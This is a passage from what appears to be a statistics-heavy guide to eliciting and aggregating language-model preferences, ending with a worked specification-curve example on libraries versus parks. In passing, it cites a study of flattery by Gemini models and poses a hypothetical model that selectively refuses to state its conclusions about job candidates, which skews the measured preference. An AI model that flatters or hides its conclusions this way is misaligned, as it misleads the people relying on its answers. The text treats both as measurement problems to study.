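If a model has a 55% probability of choosing the library at temperature 1, about 550 of a thousand replies would choose it, with a standard deviation of about 16, whereas all thousand would at temperature 0 (greedy decoding).

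Greedy decoding also magnifies small differences between prompts. If a paraphrase lowers the library's probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the net preference moves from 0.02 to −0.02 at temperature 1, but from 1 to −1 at temperature 0. A specification curve for a single question could therefore jump from one extreme to the other even though the probabilities have barely changed.

Rankings of many options are more stable, because changing the temperature doesn't change which side of a pair is ahead. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) examines how Llama 3.3 70B ranks 15 countries in different contexts. The rankings at temperatures from 0 to 0.8 were nearly identical to those at temperature 1, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.976. However, more comparisons between contexts were significant at the lower temperatures (25 to 31 of 60) than at temperature 1 (22 of 60), as one would expect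 if lower temperatures exaggerate the same preferences.

Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens, taken in order until their combined probability reaches p, and discards the rest. With p set to 0.9, a 55–45 split between two letters stays the same because both are needed to reach 0.9, but a 92–8 split becomes unanimous because the more likely letter alone is enough. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) notes that turning top-p off keeps the full distribution.

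Reasoning effort controls how much a model writes before it answers, and its effect is harder to predict. Suppose a model choosing between a park and a library opens its reasoning with the cost of books in 40% of samples at temperature 1, with children in 30% and with pensioners in 30%. It picks the park when it opens with cost and the library otherwise, so it picks the library 60% of the time. If each opening is a single token, greedy decoding always starts with cost, the most likely one, and the model always picks the park. With reasoning on, temperature 0 can therefore reverse a preference as well as exaggerate it.

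Won and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 with and without reasoning, sending the dilemmas directly to the model in both cases. Reasoning reduced the average size of its net preference from 0.79 to 0.67 and the number of position-locked dilemmas from five to three. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), going from no reasoning to low effort changed one of the study's measures by 0.045 on one survey and 0.110 on another, while any further increase in effort changed it by at most 0.031.

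Comparisons between models with and without reasoning may involve more than one change. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) told models without reasoning to respond with only "A" or "B", but told reasoning models to take their time and finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". The prompt and the parsing rule changed along with the reasoning, so a difference in the results could come from any of them.

Researchers can't always choose these settings. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered no temperature control, which ruled out a test at temperature 0.

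### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but two runs of the same prompt can still differ. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. If a computer kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101.

A server handles several requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the same request can land in a different batch next time. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that gives varying server load as the main reason nearly all language model services are unpredictable.

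The rounding differences are tiny. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that they change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied, so they probably wouldn't reverse a 55–45 lean. Long replies are more vulnerable because one changed word can change the rest of the reasoning. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites earlier work that found such variation in the parsed answers as well as the raw text.

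Researchers who run an open model themselves can prevent this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server mode that gives the same output regardless of the batch but runs about 34% slower. The mode accepts a fixed random seed for each request, which makes answers at higher temperatures repeatable too. With a commercial model, researchers usually have to repeat the prompt and report how much the answers vary.

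### Reading the reply

The way to read an answer that takes the least compute is to look up the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the reply and rescale them to add up to 1. A single call then gives the 0.55 with no sampling noise. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of open models this way, so temperature does not affect their estimates for those models.

However, the reply might not have started with either letter. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example "As an AI model I cannot", whose first token is "As". Suppose "A" has a probability of 3%, "B" has 1%, and other openings share the remaining 96%. Rescaling gives A 75%, a net preference of 0.5, even though the model would hardly ever have answered with a letter. Buchanan and Foster also calculate the combined probability of the permitted answers. Here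 it would be 0.04, which is a clear warning that the rescaled preference is unreliable.

Providers of commercial models often don't supply token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI supplied them for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but that they were unavailable for Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Another method is to generate the text and search it for a letter or number. This works well for one-letter replies, but a careless rule would read "A library would help more people" as choosing Option A. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) warns about replies such as "My answer is neither Option 1 nor 4", which mention only the options the model rejects. Won and colleagues recorded a parser fault in their study that wrongly made a model's choices look uncommitted.

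A second language model can classify replies like these, but its labels need checking. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) labelled 2,070 replies to opinion questions by hand. String matching classified 55% of the test replies correctly. Mistral 7B, a small language model, classified 35% correctly without examples and 99% after training on 1,000 of the labelled replies.

Larger models may not need that training. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 sorted open-ended answers into five ordered categories. Two people checked 100 of these labels and found only four that were off by two or more points. That check ignores one-point errors, which could matter if the preference is small. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same label to 96.9% of about 573,000 outputs, though the task was to detect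 written reasoning rather than preferences. Two models can also make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### How often the methods disagree

Wang and colleagues asked six models 414 opinion questions and compared the answer read from the first token with the answer in the full reply. For Llama 2 7B, the two differed up to 66% of the time, partly because the model refused so many questions. For the 70B version, they differed as little as 13% of the time. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement in most cases but didn't remove it. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", about 85% of Llama 2 70B's first-token answers were "C".

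These models are old, but later work found similar problems. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten models, using 32 million simulated responses. They reversed the answer options and replaced their text with letters, then measured how well the answers agreed across versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the largest models, the score was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 for constrained decoding, which lets the model write only valid answers, and 0.76 for open-ended replies that the same model then classified.

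Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, are more sceptical about forcing an answer. They asked five small open models which of two responses was better and told them to reply with one character. On a set of hard technical questions, three Qwen3 models would have started with something other than an answer letter on 12–49% of pairs. For 924 such pairs, Villuri and colleagues still compared the first-token probabilities of the two answer letters and chose the more probable letter. This method picked the same position in both orders of the responses 90% of the time, almost always the first position, while the models' full replies did so only 47% of the time. Even when a model did start with an answer letter, its full reply ended with the other letter in up to 5.5% of cases.

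The difference between the two studies probably comes from the task. Ahnert and colleagues asked models to predict a person's opinion from a short profile, which takes little reasoning. Villuri and colleagues' technical questions can take several steps of reasoning to answer, and on simpler comparisons Qwen3 8B always started with a letter. Villuri and colleagues tested judgements of quality, but a hard moral dilemma might have the same effect. If so, averaging over both orders would make the forced answers look like indifference.

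### Refusals and malformed replies

First-token readings also hide refusals. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B one set of moral scenarios, it refused every question, but the first-token method still recorded an answer to each.

Dropping refusals biases the result if they depend on what the model was about to choose. Suppose a model reasons about job candidates from groups X and Y and concludes in favour of each group half the time, but refuses to state 10% of its conclusions for X and 60% of those for Y. Out of 100 replies, 45 choose X, 20 choose Y and 35 are refusals. Dropping the refusals gives X 69% of the votes and a net preference of 0.38. Keeping them in the denominator gives 0.25, but the net preference in the model's reasoning was 0.

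Researchers who see only the final replies can at least report lower and upper limits on the net preference. It would be −0.10 if every refusal hid a choice of Y, and 0.60 if every refusal hid a choice of X.

Asking again doesn't solve the problem, because each retry has the same bias. With up to three retries, only 1.5% of prompts in this example would end without an answer, so the data would look almost complete, but X would still get 69% of the answers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) retries invalid or truncated replies up to three times and treats any that still fail as missing. Publishing the failure rate for the first attempt would show how much the retries might hide.

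Excluding whole questions can also tilt a study towards safe topics. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) dropped survey questions that at least one model refused completely. These included the two that human respondents most often declined to answer, which asked where they stood on the left–right scale and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work.

Invalid replies can be refusals, malformed text or empty output. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found far more invalid replies from base models, which have had no training in following instructions, than from instruction-tuned ones. A few of the tuned models' invalid replies were refusals, for example to make a hiring decision. DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned empty replies when Won and colleagues gave it no room for reasoning. Counting each kind separately would help readers tell refusals from technical faults.

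### Three scores for the same choices

Even a complete set of valid votes can produce more than one ranking. Suppose a model compares a library with a park 10 times and the park with a car park 30 times, and rates each preference as slight or strong. A slight preference scores 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, and a strong one scores 2 and −2.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Library or park | Library wins 6, all slight; park wins 4, all strong |
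| Park or car park | Park wins 27, all strong; car park wins 3, all slight |

| Option | Win rate | Mean rating | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 60% | −0.2 | 2.60 |
| Park | 77.5% | 1.3 | 2.20 |
| Car park | 10% | −1.7 | 0 |

The park has the best win rate because most of its comparisons were with a car park. The Bradley–Terry model adjusts for the strength of each option's opponents. The park's odds against the car park are 27 to 3, so its score is ln 9, or 2.20, with the car park fixed at 0. The library's odds against the park are 6 to 4, so it ranks first, with a score ln 1.5, or 0.41, higher than the park's.

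Another reason the mean rating favours the park is that, even in their direct comparison, the park's four strong wins outweigh the library's six slight ones.

The Bradley–Terry ranking may not be right. The library's lead comes from ten replies, and a fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses 38% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts that the library would beat the car park 93% of the time, although nobody asked about that pair.

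If every pair appears equally often, win rates and Bradley–Terry scores always give the same order. This holds for the data from Chawla and colleagues, who asked about every pair, but not for *Utility Engineering*, whose program selects pairs with similar utilities more often. Most options there are compared with near-equals, which pulls their win rates towards 50%.

Aggregation can also interact with decoding. At temperature 0, an option may win every comparison, and its best-fitting Bradley–Terry score is then infinite. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which ranks models by the quality of their answers, keeps scores finite by adding a small penalty for large ones. The gaps between unanimous winners and losers then depend on the size of the penalty.

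### Elo and the order of matches

Elo ratings assume that a player's strength can change over time. After each match, a player's rating $R$ becomes

$$R' = R + K(S-E)$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the probability of winning that the current ratings predict, and $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating.

Because each update starts from the current ratings, later matches count for more. If options X and Y start with equal ratings, $K$ is 32, and X wins ten times before Y wins ten times, Y finishes about 130 points ahead, which implies a 68% chance of beating X. Reversing the order puts X ahead by the same amount. A Bradley–Terry model would rate the two options equally in both cases.

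This could easily happen in a preference study. If a model always picks the first option, and the program runs ten trials with X first and then ten with Y first, X will win the first ten and Y the last ten. Elo would then rate Y above X, even though the model has only a position bias.

*PARIKSHA* (2024) points out that a language model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further, so there is no reason to count later matches more heavily. Researchers can instead fit a Bradley–Terry model, or shuffle the matches many times and average the ratings, as *Elo Uncovered* (2023) did.

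### Separating preference from error

The Bradley–Terry model treats inconsistent choices as random error around a fixed score. Buchanan and Foster show that sampling a token works the same way, because it is mathematically equivalent to adding random error, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total.

Choices alone therefore can't separate the strength of a preference from the amount of noise. A gap of 2 between two scores at temperature 2 produces the same choices as a gap of 1 at temperature 1. But the ratio of two preferences can stay the same when the temperature changes. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments and estimated how much each model valued a higher return and disliked risk. They measured risk aversion as the ratio of the two, which temperature doesn't change because a higher temperature weakens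 both effects on the choices by the same factor. All twelve models were risk-averse. The strength of their preferences was less stable, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change it.

Some errors don't depend on how close the choice is. For models that say they are picking at random, Chawla and colleagues add a probability α of a coin toss:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\alpha}{2}+(1-\alpha)\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

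Suppose one option wins 70% of the time. The gap between the scores is 0.85 if α is 0, but 1.61 if α is 0.4, because the 40% of answers decided by coin toss hide a stronger preference. The win rate for one pair can't distinguish these cases, but easy choices can, because with α at 0.4 even the most obvious winner would lose 20% of the time.

Abels and colleagues use a similar statistical model to study how three language models divide money between themselves, a partner and the environment. It estimates how often the language models choose at random (the lapse rate) and how closely their other choices follow their preferences. To help estimate both, they repeated 100 scenarios ten times in each of three games. When asked directly, the language models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally, but in the games the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. Even after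 allowing for error, a researcher may therefore find different preferences with different types of task.

An error term can also absorb behaviour that isn't random. If a model always picks the first option and the researcher averages over both orders, the best fit is α = 1, as if every choice were a coin toss. A model that used two opposite preference orderings, each half the time, would produce the same fit.

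Chawla and colleagues checked whether differences between prompts or orders could explain the inconsistencies they found. When they analysed each prompt and order separately, the choices still did not fit a single preference ordering with random error. Their mixture model estimated that Gemma 4 31B used one preference ordering in the Moral Machine dilemmas and DeepSeek-R1 14B used nearly five. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B is doubtful because, in tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

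### What researchers can test without new answers

Whether researchers can revisit these decisions later depends on what the program saved.

| Decision | Can saved answers test it? |
|---|---|
| Temperature or top-p | Only for one-token replies, and only with saved token probabilities |
| Reasoning effort | No |
| First-token reading | Only with saved token probabilities |
| Letter matching or classification by a second model | Yes, with the full text |
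| Dropping refusals or keeping them in the denominator | Yes, with a record of every refusal |
| Retrying failed replies | Only to undo the retries, with a record of every attempt |
| Win rate, Bradley–Terry, Elo or a lapse rate | Yes |
| Mean rating | Only if the model gave ratings |

Classifying saved replies with a second model requires new calls to that model, but not to the one under study. If the program saved only the letter it extracted from each reply, researchers can't test another parsing rule without collecting the replies again.

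## Building and testing a specification curve: a worked example

We can work through the whole procedure by hand with a small invented study. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model favours libraries over parks. She writes descriptions of 20 towns, such as a fishing port with an ageing population. For each town, she asks the model whether it would rather the town built a library or a park. She collects ten answers per town, five with the library listed first and five with the park listed first, so one set contains 200 answers.

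She can't settle three decisions, each with two options. The prompt can force a choice or allow "no preference". The question can use "prefer" (wording 1) or "rather have" (wording 2). Parser 1 counts the first place a reply names and parser 2 counts the last, so they disagree on replies such as "A library would be lovely, but I'd pick the park." Both parsers run on the same saved replies, so the study needs four sets of replies, one for each combination of prompt and wording, to produce eight specifications.

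| | Wording 1, parser 1 | Wording 1, parser 2 | Wording 2, parser 1 | Wording 2, parser 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Neutral option | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

Each number is a net preference for the library. To draw the curve, she sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the options behind each one underneath:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
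|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Net preference** | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Forced choice | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Neutral option | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| Wording 1 | | | ● | ● | | | ● | ● |
| Wording 2 | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | | |
| Parser 1 | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| Parser 2 | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | |

The median of the eight estimates is 0.20, and six of them are positive. The forced choices fill the right half of the table and the neutral versions fill the left half, while the parser marks alternate.

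If she had reported only the 0.47, readers couldn't have known that it was the highest of eight estimates. Its m-value, Miao and colleagues' measure of extremeness, is 2 × 1/8, or 0.25. No result among eight different estimates can have a lower m-value, so a grid this small can't provide strong evidence of cherry-picking.

The median of 0.20 combines forced-choice specifications with ones that allow a neutral answer, and it describes neither group well. The forced-choice estimates are all positive, with a median of 0.35. When a neutral answer is allowed, the median is 0.05 and two of the four estimates are positive. Combining the groups is defensible only for an exploratory claim about direction.

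### Calculating η² by hand

Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation among the estimates that goes with one decision:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_o n_o(\bar y_o-\bar y)^2}{\sum_s (y_s-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_s$ is the estimate from specification $s$, $\bar y$ is the mean of all the estimates, and $\bar y_o$ is the mean of the $n_o$ estimates that use option $o$.

The mean of the eight estimates is 0.20. Their distances from it are 0.27, 0.23, 0.07 and 0.03, each once above the mean and once below. The eight squared distances sum to 0.2632, the denominator for every decision.

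The four forced-choice estimates average 0.35 and the four neutral ones average 0.05. Both averages are 0.15 from the overall mean, so the numerator for the answer options is 8 × 0.15², or 0.18.

| Decision | Mean with each option | Numerator | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | Forced 0.35, neutral 0.05 | 0.1800 | 0.68 |
| Wording | Wording 1 0.30, wording 2 0.10 | 0.0800 | 0.30 |
| Parser | Parser 1 0.22, parser 2 0.18 | 0.0032 | 0.01 |

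Whether wording appears to matter less than the answer options depends on which alternatives she included. If she adds a third wording that gives results 0.20 lower than wording 2 throughout, the η² for wording rises to 0.54 and the η² for the answer options falls to 0.45, though the neutral option still lowers the result by 0.30. If she goes back to two wordings and drops the forced choices, wording accounts for 0.96 of the variation among the four remaining estimates, though its effect is still 0.20. Published values of η² are therefore hard to compare between studies, and it helps to report the means as well.

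### When two decisions interact

In this example, wording 2 lowers the result by 0.20 whether or not there is a neutral option. The three numerators sum to exactly 0.2632 because the effects add up, which they rarely do so exactly in real results.

Suppose instead that the preference appears only with a forced choice and wording 1, where the two parsers give 0.47 and 0.43. Every other combination gives 0.07 with parser 1 and 0.03 with parser 2. The answer options and the wording now each have an η² of 0.33. Their interaction, the part of the variation that depends on the combination of the two, also has an η² of 0.33, and the parser has 0.01. Someone who reported only the three separate values would leave a third of the variation unexplained and might miss the main result, that the preference appears only when both conditions are met.

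An interaction between two decisions can account for all the variance. If wording 2 reversed the preference under forced choice and wording 1 reversed it with a neutral option, the average result could be the same for both wordings and for both response formats, and each decision would have an η² of zero.

### Do the negative estimates differ from zero?

Two of the original eight estimates are negative, but that doesn't necessarily mean that the model prefers parks under those specifications. To calculate the sampling noise, score each reply as 1 for the library, −1 for the park and 0 for no preference. If *d* is the share of replies that take a side and *p* is the net preference, the standard error for *n* independent replies is

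$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{d-p^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that 120 of the 200 replies to the neutral version are "no preference". Under wording 2, parser 2 classifies the other 80 as 33 for libraries and 47 for parks, which gives the estimate of −0.07. With *d* at 0.4, the standard error is 0.044 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.02. The interval for the −0.03 estimate runs from −0.12 to 0.06. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The two are also nearly duplicates, because the parsers disagree on only four of the 200 replies.

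So there is no good evidence that the preference reverses. The curve has six positive estimates and two that are compatible with no preference.

### Ten answers about one town

That calculation treated the 200 replies as independent, but the researcher asked about only 20 towns. If the model nearly always picks a library for a university town, the second to tenth replies about that town add little information about other towns.

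Whether replies about the same town can be treated as independent depends on the claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, accepts that repeated answers in fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's output for a given prompt. If the claim covers only these 20 towns, each reply can count separately. If the claim is about libraries and parks in general, the towns are a sample, and replies about the same town are not independent.

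The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of replies per item and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the replies to one item are. ρ is 0 if replies to the same item are no more alike than replies to different items, and 1 if they are identical. With ten replies per town and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 200 replies carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the standard errors grow by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.92.

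| Specification | Net preference | Standard error, 200 independent replies | Standard error, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced, wording 1, parser 1 | 0.47 | 0.062 | 0.120 |
| Forced, wording 2, parser 2 | 0.23 | 0.069 | 0.132 |
| Neutral, wording 1, parser 1 | 0.17 | 0.043 | 0.083 |
| Neutral, wording 2, parser 2 | −0.07 | 0.044 | 0.085 |

Before the correction, 0.23 is more than three standard errors from zero. Afterwards it is 1.7, which is no longer significant.

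A ρ of 0.3 is not extreme. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, measured a ρ of 0.171 for its 350 prompts. Each prompt had about 25 replies, so even this low value meant that 8,830 replies gave only as much information as about 1,716 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged the same items ten times. ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten judgements gave only as much information as between one and two independent ones.

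Treating repeated runs as independent understates standard errors most at temperature 0, because the repeats are almost identical. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios and 6,750 runs per model. Counting every run as independent would have made its standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

More repeats can't solve this, because the replies about one town count as at most 1/ρ independent replies, or 3.3 here, however many times the researcher asks. Her 20 towns therefore count as at most 67. Asking once about each of 200 towns would take the same number of calls and give her 200 independent replies, provided that the towns are independent. They may not be if she creates them by filling in a few templates, a common practice that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats as another source of clustering.

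The simplest remedy is to average the replies for each town and calculate the standard error from the 20 averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for tests of ability. He also recommends comparing two models by their difference on each question, and two wordings can be compared the same way. If the gap between wordings has a mean of 0.20 across the towns and a standard deviation of 0.5, its standard error is 0.5/√20, or 0.11, so the effect of wording is less than two standard errors from zero. The η² of 0.30 for wording does not reflect this uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the eight estimates were exact.

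### Testing the whole curve

Testing each specification separately leaves open whether the curve as a whole could have come from a model with no preference. Simonsohn and colleagues answer this kind of question with their joint test, the shuffling procedure they used on the hurricanes. They consider three ways to summarise a curve in one number:

| Summary of the curve | Hurricane names | p-value | Black names on résumés | p-value |
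|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 1.63 more deaths | .459 | 3.1 points fewer callbacks | < .002 |
| Share with the predicted sign | 1,704 of 1,728 | .156 | 90 of 90 | .125 |
| Share with the predicted sign and significant | 37 of 1,728 | .850 | 85 of 90 | < .002 |

Simonsohn and colleagues count a shuffled data set that exactly ties the observed result as half. No result can exceed 90 out of 90 estimates with the same sign, so a p-value of .125 means that a quarter of the shuffled data sets also reached 90. The median is much better evidence in that case.

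Their test assumes exchangeability, meaning that any hurricane could equally well have had any of the names. The library study has no names to shuffle, since every reply is a choice between the same two buildings. But if the model has no preference, the labels "library" and "park" are interchangeable within each town. Swapping them changes a net preference of 0.6 into −0.6. The researcher can therefore adapt the test as follows:

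1. Calculate the net preference for each town under each specification, which gives a table of 20 rows and eight columns.
2. Toss a coin for each town. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of all eight numbers in that row.
3. Average each column to get eight new estimates, and record their median.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, starting from the original table, 10,000 times.
5. Count how many medians are at least as far from zero as the original 0.20, and divide by 10,000.

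The whole row has to flip together because the eight results for a town depend on each other. If the town's residents sound like keen readers, the library will probably do well under every specification. Flipping each number separately would break this link, so the high and low estimates would mostly cancel out, the medians would stay too close to zero, and 0.20 would look more surprising than it is.

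The result depends on how much the towns differ. Suppose a town's results tend to be high or low together under all eight specifications, and the towns' typical levels have a standard deviation of 0.45. The flipped medians will then have a standard deviation of about √((0.45² + 0.20²)/20), or 0.11, and about 7% of them will be at least 0.20 from zero, so a model with no preference could plausibly produce this curve.

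With 40 towns and the same amount of variation, the p-value would be about .01. Keeping 20 towns and asking about each one 20 times would take the same number of calls but only reduce the p-value to about .06 (with ρ at 0.3). Very small sets of items can't give a significant result. With five towns, there are 32 possible patterns of flips, and two of them, the original and its mirror image, always give a median of the same size as the original, so the p-value can't go below 2/32, or about .06.

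To get a confidence interval as well, the researcher can draw 20 towns at random from her list, allowing repeats, and recalculate the median from their complete rows. Doing this 1,000 times shows how far the median varies with the choice of towns. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgements, resampled its 63 items this way.

### The symmetry assumption

The sign-flip test assumes that, without a preference, each row of results is as likely as the same row with its signs reversed. A fault in the procedure can break this symmetry, and the researcher would mistake the fault for a preference. Asking in both orders guards against position bias, but a parser that counts "there is no parking" as a vote for the park would still bias the results toward the park.

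Symmetry can also fail if the model has preferences about individual towns that cancel out on average. For example, it might slightly favour the library in 18 towns and strongly favour the park in two. Flipping signs is then only approximately valid, though the approximation improves with more towns, as long as no single town dominates the total. The towns also have to be independent, so if several come from one template, their signs should be flipped or kept together.

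### Choosing a specification after seeing the results

A significant joint test would suggest that the model has a preference under at least one specification, but it wouldn't identify which one. Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2024), in *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*, developed a method that lets researchers choose a specification after seeing all the results. This method also flips signs, applying the same flip to each observation in every specification.

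To correct for the researcher having picked the highest of eight estimates, the method divides each estimate by its standard error. After every round of flips, it records the largest of these ratios, ignoring their signs. It then compares each original ratio with these maximums. The ratio for her estimate of 0.47 therefore has to exceed the largest ratios that chance produces across all eight specifications.

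A cruder alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which here multiplies every p-value by eight. It is usually too strict for a multiverse because it ignores how similar the specifications are. Even so, the estimate of 0.47 would remain significant, since it is 3.9 standard errors from zero after the correction for repeated replies. This is consistent with the p-value of .07 for the median, because a preference limited to a few specifications may hardly change the median. The evidence that the model picks the library when it has to choose, under wording 1, is stronger than the evidence for the broader claim.

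Girardi and colleagues' method requires researchers to fix the list of specifications before the analysis, so it does not protect someone who adds a ninth after seeing the first eight. The original version also assumes independent observations. Vesely and Andreella (2026), in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*, extend it to grouped data by summarising each group and then flipping the summaries, which here means flipping by town.

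Researchers who model individual replies face a further problem when the outcomes are either 0 or 1, as in forced choices. When a study has no random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues create data without an effect by subtracting the estimated effect from every observation and resampling the results. Girardi and colleagues show that this fails for binary outcomes. A standard model for such data uses the log-odds scale, where 0 becomes minus infinity and subtracting any effect leaves it unchanged. The resampled data therefore still contain the effect.

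### Twenty-seven estimates from nine models

Agreement among specifications is easy to mistake for repeated confirmation. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) examines debates between three copies of the same model, to see whether models that readily change their answers under pressure are also more likely to turn a correct majority into a wrong one. One of its checks is a specification curve with 27 estimates. Of these, 24 come from crossing four measures of the first tendency with three of the second, with and without an adjustment, and the other three come from resampled data. All 27 are positive, with a median of 0.62.

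The 27 cells are not independent, because they all use the same nine models. If the models that changed their answers most readily also happened to do badly in the debates, nearly all the cells would be positive together. The chance of getting 27 positive results with no real relationship would be about 1 in 134 million only if the cells were independent studies. A correlation of 0.62 across nine models has a p-value of roughly .08, and recalculating it in 26 similar ways can't add much evidence.

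The design effect shows roughly how little the extra cells add. If the errors in the 27 estimates have an average correlation of 0.8, the estimates contain as much information as 27/(1 + 26 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent ones. In their main analysis, Li and colleagues averaged the results from 14 models within seven families, because related models aren't independent either.

The economic study *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (October 2026) handles dependence among specifications well. It reports that 198 of its 200 estimates are negative, but describes the specifications as highly dependent and deliberately doesn't count the significant ones as evidence.

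In the library study, two parsers applied to the same replies give almost completely dependent results. Results from two wordings are less dependent because each wording has its own replies, and averaging over wordings reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers. Averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty about towns, because all the specifications use the same 20 towns, so independent confirmation would require new ones.

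### The cost of a larger grid

A more realistic study might use five wordings, two orders, three sets of answer options and three temperatures. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 90 sets of answers. With two parsers and three aggregation rules, each set yields six estimates, for a total of 540 specifications.

If each set requires 2,000 calls to the model, such as ten for each of 200 towns, the study needs 180,000 calls. Adding another two-way elicitation decision, such as turning reasoning on or off, would double this to 360,000. Repeating the original grid on ten models would take 1.8 million calls.

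If one of the three temperatures is 0, the repeats in the 30 sets run at that temperature will be nearly identical, so one call per town is almost as good as ten. Making one call per town reduces each of those sets from 2,000 calls to 200 and saves 54,000 calls in total. The researcher might still repeat a few towns to check how much the answers vary.

### Running part of the grid at random

If the full grid is too expensive, the researcher can run a random sample of it. Crainic, Yee and Koh's *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, a study of simulated American voters, used 600 of the 2,592 specifications in its multiverse.

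She should draw sets of answers, not individual specifications. Applying all six analyses to each of 30 sets gives her 180 specifications and needs only 60,000 calls. If she instead picked 180 of the 540 specifications at random, they would involve about 82 of the 90 sets, so she would save hardly any calls.

A random sample gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the share of positive results. Suppose 75% of the 90 sets would favour the library under a given parser and aggregation rule. The share in a sample of 30 has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so anything from 62% to 88% would be unsurprising. Sampling can also miss an unusual combination. If the preference reverses only with one particular wording, order and set of answer options, the reversal will appear in only three of the 90 sets (one at each temperature), and a random sample of 30 will miss all three 29%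 of the time.

### Fractional designs

A fractional design chooses the specifications systematically so that the options stay balanced. Four of the eight in the original study are enough to illustrate it:

| Answer options | Wording | Parser | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Forced choice | 2 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Neutral option | 1 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Neutral option | 2 | 1 | −0.03 |

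Every option appears twice, and every pair of options from different decisions appears once. The forced choices average 0.35 and the neutral versions 0.05, exactly as in the full grid. The means for wording and parser also match. (There would be no reason to skip a parser in practice, but the arithmetic is the same for three elicitation decisions.)

This works so well because the effects are additive. In the version where the preference appears only with a forced choice and wording 1, the same four specifications give 0.47, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.07. Parser 1 averages 0.27 and parser 2 averages 0.03, a gap of 0.24, when the true gap is 0.04. The only specification with a strong preference uses parser 1, so the interaction between the other two decisions looks like an effect of the parser.

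For the larger grid, she could run three of the nine combinations of answer options and temperature for each of the ten combinations of wording and order. She would choose the three so that each set of answer options and each temperature appears once, and vary how they are paired from one combination of wording and order to the next. This also takes 30 sets and 60,000 calls, and every pair of options from different decisions appears together at least twice.

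A random sample is better for estimating the median or the share of positive results, because it doesn't require the effects to be additive. A fractional design usually measures the effect of each decision more precisely, provided that the interactions are small. The researcher could also start with the fractional design and then run the missing combinations of the two decisions with the largest effects. She should write down that rule in advance.

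## What the large multiverse studies have found

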